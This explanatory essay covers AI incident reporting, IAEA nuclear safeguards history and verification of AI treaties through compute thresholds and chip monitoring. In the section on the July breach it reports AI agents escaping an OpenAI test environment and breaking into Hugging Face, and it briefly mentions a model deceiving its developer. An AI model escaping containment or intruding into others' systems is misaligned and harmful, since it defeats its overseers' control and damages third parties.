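### Lines that nobody answered

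China and the United States already have a leaders' hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh describe their record in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. American calls on the hotline went unanswered after NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The defence link went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even in normal times, callers on the defence link have to give 48 hours' notice.

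In each of these cases China had a grievance and showed it by refusing to talk. An AI accident need not involve a grievance, so the new channel has a better chance of working. But one side might well suspect that an accident was an attack, which could lead to another refusal to talk when a conversation would help most.

Elmgren and Koh designed their proposal around this history. They want civilian agencies to run the channel because military ties are usually the first to suffer in a dispute. The State Department would lead for the United States, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the foreign ministry would lead for China, with help from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The channel would carry technical facts about shared dangers such as malfunctions, stolen models or misuse by criminals. Messages about attacks by one state on the other would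 go through other channels. Warnings would be voluntary, and officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies so someone always knew how the system worked.

Routine messages may be the most valuable part of an alert channel. Under the New START arms treaty, American and Russian duty officers sent each other around two thousand notifications a year about missiles and bombers through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Staff who handle several messages a day will notice when the line is down. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a similar lesson from the US-China military talks on safety at sea, which have lasted best when meetings were regular and the subject stayed narrow.

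Researchers in the US and China would start with much the same subjects. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for cooperation, including measures to reduce cyber incidents that involve AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes starting with narrow technical problems and leaving red lines and limits on releases until the two sides trust each other more.

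### Who would have had to report the July breach

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first left their test environment at OpenAI. Both companies are American, but developers worldwide rely on Hugging Face, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish their open-weight models there.

If a treaty like the 1986 convention had covered AI, it would have bound the US government, so American law would first have had to require OpenAI to tell an American agency. The government would then have had to judge whether the breach could do significant harm abroad. It would probably have decided that it could if the agents might have altered a model or exposed passwords that foreign developers relied on. The government would then have had to notify the affected countries straight away, along with whichever agency played the IAEA's part. Because there were users in nearly every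 country, the simplest course would have been to tell the agency and let it alert the rest. The first message could have covered only when the agents got out, which systems they had entered and whether they were still active. An explanation of why the agents did it could wait for an inquiry, as it does after an air accident.

The duty to notify other countries of a nuclear accident applies even when a release is only likely, so a similar duty for AI could have begun once OpenAI knew that its agents were loose on the internet, before they had entered anyone's systems. The victim may also be the first to notice, and a company in Hugging Face's position might see an intruder without knowing that it was an AI agent, let alone whose. Sweden was in a similar position on the morning of 28 April 1986, but Swedish scientists could soon work out roughly where the fallout had come from, using its chemical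 signature and the wind. Investigators often cannot work out where a computer intrusion came from. An AI treaty would therefore need to require the victim's government, as well as the developer's, to report what it has seen.

The US-China channel was not available in July because the two governments agreed on it only in September. If it had existed, an American official would have had to notify a Chinese counterpart and nobody else. Whether the break-in would have required a warning depends on the definition of "incident", which is missing. Elmgren and Koh would reserve the word for events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, which would exclude a quickly contained break-in. Bessent, as EconoTimes reported it, described prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, which could easily include this one.

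Washington would have had some reason to call even without a duty to do so. Chinese developers might have needed to check their files for tampering. If the agents had gone on to attack a company in China, engineers there would have seen the attack coming from a leading American AI developer and might reasonably have taken it for an American intelligence operation. But calling would also have revealed to a rival that OpenAI's containment had failed, and something about what its agents could do. Without an agreed trigger or deadline, an official could spend days weighing these considerations, and agents working at machine speed can do a lot in that time.

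Both schemes also depend on the developer telling its own government, and Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped. They would still set up the channel now, because national systems could take too long to mature. Some reporting rules did exist in July. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the EU rules applied would depend partly on which model the agents were running on. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives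 its developer in a way that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe.

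## How the IAEA inspects, and what follows a violation

Unlike nuclear safety rules, safeguards have to work even when a government is lying about its nuclear material. The first treaty that required inspectors to check for such deception across whole countries came twenty-five years after Hiroshima, and governments accepted it only as part of a bargain.

### The bargain

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the UN that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The officials and scientists who had developed the idea doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because a power programme and a bomb programme use much of the same material and equipment. Baruch added that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give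 up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan was effectively dead by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, proposing an agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and distribute it for power, medicine and farming. The IAEA's Statute took effect in July 1957 and required the agency to promote nuclear technology as well as check how states used it.

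For more than a decade, during which France and China tested nuclear bombs, the IAEA had little to check. The United States preferred to supply reactors under its own agreements, with its own right to inspect, so hardly any material passed through the agency. The agency's first safeguards agreement, in 1959, covered three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Its first general rules, in 1961, applied only to small reactors. It had no rules for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, until 1966.

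The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the agency a much larger task. Members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one and accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and countries that had the technology promised to share it. The five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They have cut their arsenals a great deal since the 1980s but still have more than 11,000 warheads. India called the treaty discriminatory and never joined. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out.

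West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The model agreement that governments negotiated in the early 1970s therefore confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. This made safeguards easier to accept but gave inspectors little chance of finding a secret plant.

### Declaring and counting

A state first declares its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the design with the building, partly to check that material can't be removed by an undeclared route. The current rule requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The original rule normally let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when construction might be nearly complete.

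The operator then keeps accounts for each area of the plant, and the state sends reports based on them to Vienna. The IAEA calculates "material unaccounted for" as follows:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,000 kg, ships 6,900 kg and ends with 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. At a power reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, any shortfall points to a problem. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, the operator has to measure the material, so some discrepancy is normal.

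The agency needs to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how quickly it should detect one. To judge size, it uses "significant quantities", the approximate amounts with which a state might be able to make a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form useful in weapons, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 is called highly enriched.

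| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other pure forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

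The times assume that the state has already built and tested the rest of the weapon. The agency may accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thought the estimate of 7–10 days to make bomb parts was realistic, since American workers had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore found the agency's one-month detection goal hard to understand, because a state could finish the parts before the agency was due to notice. In his view, even prompt detection would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report, let alone for diplomats to stop the work.

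Cochran also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. He estimated that a highly skilled maker would need 1 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton weapon, while an unskilled maker would need 6 kg for a 20-kiloton weapon. By these estimates, the agency's figure of 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture, is reasonable for an unskilled maker but too high for a highly skilled one.

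### Why accounting is not enough

The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its accounts. On 7,000 kg a year, that is a standard error of 70 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 70, or about 115 kg. For a real loss to exceed that level 95% of the time, it would have to be larger by the same amount again. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the combined formula:

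3.29 × 1% × 7,000 kg ≈ 230 kg

That is nearly 29 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely higher than if nobody had taken anything.

Taking a full inventory every month would help, but the same formula still gives about 19 kg, which is more than two significant quantities, and a patient thief could take less than that each time. Full inventories also interrupt production, so the standard practice is to take one a year.

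Lyman describes a Japanese plutonium fuel plant whose accounts were about 69 kg short by 1994. Plutonium powder had stuck to the inside of the equipment, but the instrument used to measure it there was uncertain by about 15%, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator resisted opening the equipment until an American campaign group publicised the discrepancy. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

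A broken pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first hint of the leak came from the plant's nuclear material accounts rather than its safety instruments, and only after about eight months.

### What else inspectors use

Besides accounting for nuclear material, inspectors put seals on containers and equipment to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where used fuel is stored, according to NTI's guide to safeguards. Older IAEA figures posted by the American Nuclear Society list 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras. Someone who stole 8 kg of plutonium would have to get it past seals, cameras and radiation detectors, and also hide the loss in the accounts.

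Inspectors also visit at short notice and take their own samples. In the 1990s they began wiping surfaces to collect dust, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium far beyond the level it declared. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Cochran quotes, thought this technique had dramatically improved confidence in the agency's ability to detect such enrichment. Miller warned that inspectors still could not tell if a plant was secretly producing extra low-enriched uranium, which could feed a hidden enrichment plant elsewhere. He estimated that a hidden plant able to supply one bomb a year could fit into 500 square metres, about the area of two tennis courts.

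Critics doubt that these checks make up for the weakness of accounting at the largest plants. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) called for a halt to the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, because inspectors could not be confident of detecting the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The critics' case is strongest for reprocessing plants. Most countries have none, and their reactor fuel is much easier to count.

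Since the 1990s, the IAEA has also evaluated each state as a whole. Analysts work out the routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. For example, it could divert used fuel from a reactor, extract the plutonium at a declared laboratory and turn it into metal at a secret site. They compare inspection results with trade data, satellite images and other information, and send inspectors to the places where a violation would be easiest or most useful. Before 1991, the agency paid much less attention to undeclared sites.

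### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, thousands of people worked on a secret weapons programme, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not visit.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September inspectors found documents about weapon design, and Iraqi forces kept them in a car park for four days when they refused to hand the papers back. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had begun a crash effort to build a bomb after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which the war interrupted. Iraq had planned to take the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded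 reactor fuel and make the bomb before anyone could stop it.

The agency had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had no good way to check whether it was complete. In 1993 it began a programme to fix this, partly under its existing powers. Other measures needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the agency's Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide it.

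A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, though they still cannot search the country at will. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

States can refuse the Additional Protocol. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards in 2024, 137 also had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA figures in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material. Brazil and Egypt were among the states without a protocol.

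### From inspectors to the Security Council

Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member governments, votes on whether the state has failed to comply. If the Board finds a breach, Article XII.C of the Statute requires it to report the case to the Security Council and call on the state to comply. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance or suspend the state's membership rights.

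Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Its five permanent members, each of which has a veto, are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Baruch had tried to remove the veto, but the final system left it in place.

The Board has reported six countries to the Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their violations themselves. Politics also affects which cases reach the Council. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. The small scale and South Korea's cooperation were good reasons for leniency, but its alliance with the United States probably helped too.

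### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have much more than it had declared. The United States supplied satellite photographs of what looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection" of these sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

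The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months, but punishing it was much harder. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it then froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

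The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The Board reported it again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors returned to the main site in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. It now has around 50 warheads. In *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency still lists readiness to return "if and when requested" among its goals.

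China did not want North Korea to collapse, and the United States and South Korea feared a war that could kill huge numbers of people in Seoul. Better inspections would not have changed either concern. Defenders of the 1994 deal can fairly point out that it stopped known plutonium production for eight years, though critics reply that North Korea used those years to pursue enrichment.

### Iran before the attacks

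In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council passed six resolutions by 2010, several of which imposed sanctions.

Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it, and inspectors gained much more access, partly through the Additional Protocol. The Security Council resolution that ended the earlier ones under the deal, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also contained an unusual rule that limited the veto. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief.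 A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, but it could not veto their return.

The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early reporting of new facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. No other state without nuclear weapons had produced such material under the treaty. The stockpile contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

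On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several secret locations. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Director General Rafael Grossi said days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

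### The attacks, and what inspectors can see now

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board voted, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran accused Grossi of partiality, as Alvira (2026) recounts in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, and in July passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Israel must have been preparing its attack long before the vote, but the timing made it easy for Iran to present the inspectors as a pretext for war.

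In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. That month Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 arrangement to bring back the old UN resolutions. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) treats them as applying from 28 September, although Iran, Russia and China reject this. By November inspectors were back at many undamaged facilities. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that the Board then demanded information about the uranium stockpile, and that Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

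Inspectors lost most of their remaining access when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A few weeks earlier, they had seen regular traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and had asked to visit. Iran replied that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks. The agency maintained that no state could suspend its safeguards agreement. In early June, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, the only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities they had seen since the February attacks.

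On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to deplore Iran's failure to cooperate. In the resolution, it said it was ready to decide when to report to the Security Council and what the report would contain. A year after the finding, it still had not decided. A report would have added little further threat, since the old sanctions were already back, at least in the view of Western governments.

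The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in June, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until the two sides reached a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting in October to grant access immediately.

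Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) called it the only site they had inspected since June 2025, but they had also visited undamaged sites late that year. The same report describes a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had announced just before the first attacks. Inspectors were due to see it on the day the bombing started. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

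*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Iran has a point about the danger, because a list of where its uranium is now could serve as a list of targets, even if the agency tried to keep it secret. But Iran had restricted inspections for more than four years before anyone bombed its plants, so the attacks do not explain the whole problem.

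IAEA inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month. As of December 2026, they have not checked Iran's for about 18 months. Before the bombing, the agency had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg. The bombing destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left outsiders knowing far less about the material Iran already had.

### Cost and record

The IAEA spends around €160 million of its regular budget on safeguards each year and has fewer than 300 inspectors. It says they made more than 3,000 visits to over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. This is roughly €120,000 per location, a small fraction of what a nuclear power station costs. Governments also make voluntary contributions, and some pay their regular share late.

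The record looks good against early expectations. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them in 2026. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, and the agency then checked its records and plants to establish that it had declared all its material. As far as outsiders know, no state has made a weapon from material secretly diverted from comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Libya took on the difficulty and expense of building secret programmes, which suggests that they took the inspectors at declared sites seriously.

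Factors other than the IAEA also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, and many American allies had less need for a bomb because the United States promised to defend them. Most countries may never have wanted one. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from these other factors in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They compared countries with similar reasons to join the treaty and found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their study measured the effect of the treaty as a whole, so it cannot show how much inspections contributed.

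The civilian half of the bargain may have helped some countries towards a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a security threat. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor was not under IAEA safeguards, so the case is a stronger argument against careless exports than against inspection.

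Inspectors can also be right and have little influence. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American search teams eventually reached the same conclusion.

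## Whether the IAEA model can be carried over to AI

IAEA inspectors look for plutonium and enriched uranium because every nuclear bomb requires one or the other. The agency also relies on governments that fear the bomb, want civilian nuclear technology enough to let inspectors in, and sometimes punish a state that cheats. An agency for AI would need an equivalent of each of these, and critics have challenged every proposed equivalent.

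### Something physical to count

Supporters of the IAEA model want inspectors to count chips. Developers train frontier models on specialised chips that very few companies can make. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, considers chip supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. According to Belfield, each item of sensitive, export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

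Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Inspectors could count them exactly, as they count fuel assemblies at a power reactor.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and his co-author Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no input that governments can keep from others as they can plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make equally good ones. Afina and Lewis add in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas AI is essentially software. The chips it runs on are physical, but they give off no radiation that inspectors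 could detect.

Belfield replies that although the finished model may be intangible, the process of making it is physical. The largest known AI data centre had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the biggest sites were approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. A building like that would be very hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

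This answer works only until training ends. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that favours international limits on AI development. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the best open models, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would with stolen plutonium. A government also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to catch a forbidden model before or during training, whereas nuclear inspectors can sometimes find hidden material years later.

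### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose a treaty forbids unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $140 million. Few organisations could pay for it, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding the data centre.

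But better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, about 1,100 chips are enough after three years. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of performance with the least compute. That is the relevant measure for a government worried about who could copy a dangerous capability. In early 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, published a review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold.

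| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Chips needed after three years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3,600 | Nearly 5 years |
| Threefold | Low end of Barnett's range | 1,100 | About 3 years |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI's best guess | 29 | About 18 months |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI | One, for two weeks | About 10 months |

A single chip would probably not have enough memory to train such a model, so the bottom row should not be taken literally. But even at the tenfold rate, the equipment needed shrinks in three years from a large industrial site to a few racks. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. For chips, the equivalent quantity would fall every year. The 29 missing chips that inspectors could safely overlook today might be enough for the whole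 run three years later.

All these rates are uncertain. Ho warns that they rest on few data points and doubtful statistical assumptions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) bases an estimate of about threefold on the falling price of running models, which is not quite the same as the compute needed to train them.

Some evidence also suggests that the decline would slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In one comparison that Ho describes, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A developer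 confined to small runs would miss much of that benefit. A University of Chicago team likewise found that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

However, in September 2026 the AI company Magic, which has far fewer chips than the leading developers, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost at about $0.5 million. The result shows that a company can make large efficiency gains without a giant data centre. But the models were compared before the further training that turns them into useful assistants or agents, so the result does not show that dangerous abilities have become equally cheap.

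A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. The compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the threshold covers more and more ordinary commercial models. The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Models below the threshold also gain the capability that worried the negotiators. Supporters of thresholds disagree about which problem matters more. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier developers, while Barnett would lower it to keep dangerous models from falling below it.

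*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel would use a broad set of tests to detect when models reach a given level of performance with less compute than before. The EU already lets the European Commission update the threshold in its AI Act without sending the whole law back to parliament. But no panel can keep lowering a threshold indefinitely. At the tenfold rate, it would have to fall to 10²³ FLOP after three years, which is less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A training run of that size would cost about $140,000 at the price assumed above, so inspectors would have to monitor universities and small companies as well as a handful of large ones.

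A cap on compute could still delay AI progress. If developers use five times as much compute each year and also become ten times as efficient, their effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, or 125,000-fold in three years. If a cap stopped growth in compute but not in efficiency, the same progress would take about five years. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, three years of progress would take more than seven years under a cap. The usefulness of the delay would depend on what governments and researchers did with it.

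### Telling permitted from forbidden use

Inspectors can learn a good deal about a country's intentions from its uranium, because power stations use a low-enriched form and bombs need a highly enriched one. They can't infer intentions from chips in this way, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification lists three things that inspectors might need to establish: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for large-scale training, and whether test results for the finished models are genuine.

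*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a country has declared and finding what it has left out. The IAEA learned to make the same division after Iraq. To check declared work, verifiers could repeat small parts of a training run and see whether they get the same result. They could then compare all the declared work with an estimate of how much work the data centre has actually done.

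Governments would not want to show a rival their best models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a rival could check a model without seeing it. While the developer's chips are running, they or devices on the network cables produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that match one set of data and reveal nothing about it. The rival government keeps the strings. Later, the developer sends the encrypted code, training data and model to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the strings, run the agreed tests and release only the results. If the developer had substituted a smaller, harmless model, the strings would not match.

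The table sets out the main methods. The assessments of readiness draw mostly on the two 2025 studies.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and on-site counts | Where declared chips are | Could start now if governments allowed it | Does not show what chips are doing, or find undeclared ones |
| Records kept by the chips | Which programs ran | Some leading chips have basic features; new ones would take years to spread | Governments may not trust chips designed by a rival |
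| Devices on network cables | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | Needs development and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity matches the declared work | Needs development and testing | Gives only an estimate |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
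| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues believe that governments could eventually be confident in a system that combined several of these. They warn that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and external devices until engineers have done much more work on them. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They prefer external devices to new features inside chips, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. External devices can use older, simpler chips that two rivals could make together. Brundage co-authored both studies, so they are not fully independent.

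Power readings have the same weakness as the accounts of a large plutonium plant, because a small error in the estimate could hide a forbidden run. At the rate in the earlier example, 1.5 million chips would do about 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, and a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be only 2% of that. Inspectors at the largest sites would also need records from the chips or the network.

The equipment may also arrive too late for some purposes. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, the run in the example would need about 2,900 chips after one year and 290 after two. A system that took five years to build could not control anything developers could already train in 2026, though it could cover the much larger runs of the early 2030s. If rivals never trust the monitoring, Barnett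 suggests the crude alternative of switching off their chips and letting each other's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also stop all the chips' useful work.

Even perfect monitoring would establish only that a developer had followed the rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to show that a limit on compute, or a pass mark in a test, reduces the danger. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, whereas an AI model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison. Horowitz and Kahn therefore prefer to work through existing bodies for each use of AI, such as drug regulators and ICAO. Afina and Lewis also recommend a drug-style approval system, with audits and a gradual release of new products. These approaches are sensible for companies that might be careless, but they would be little help against a government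 hiding a training run, because drug regulators mostly examine products that companies bring to them.

### Whether governments agree on the danger

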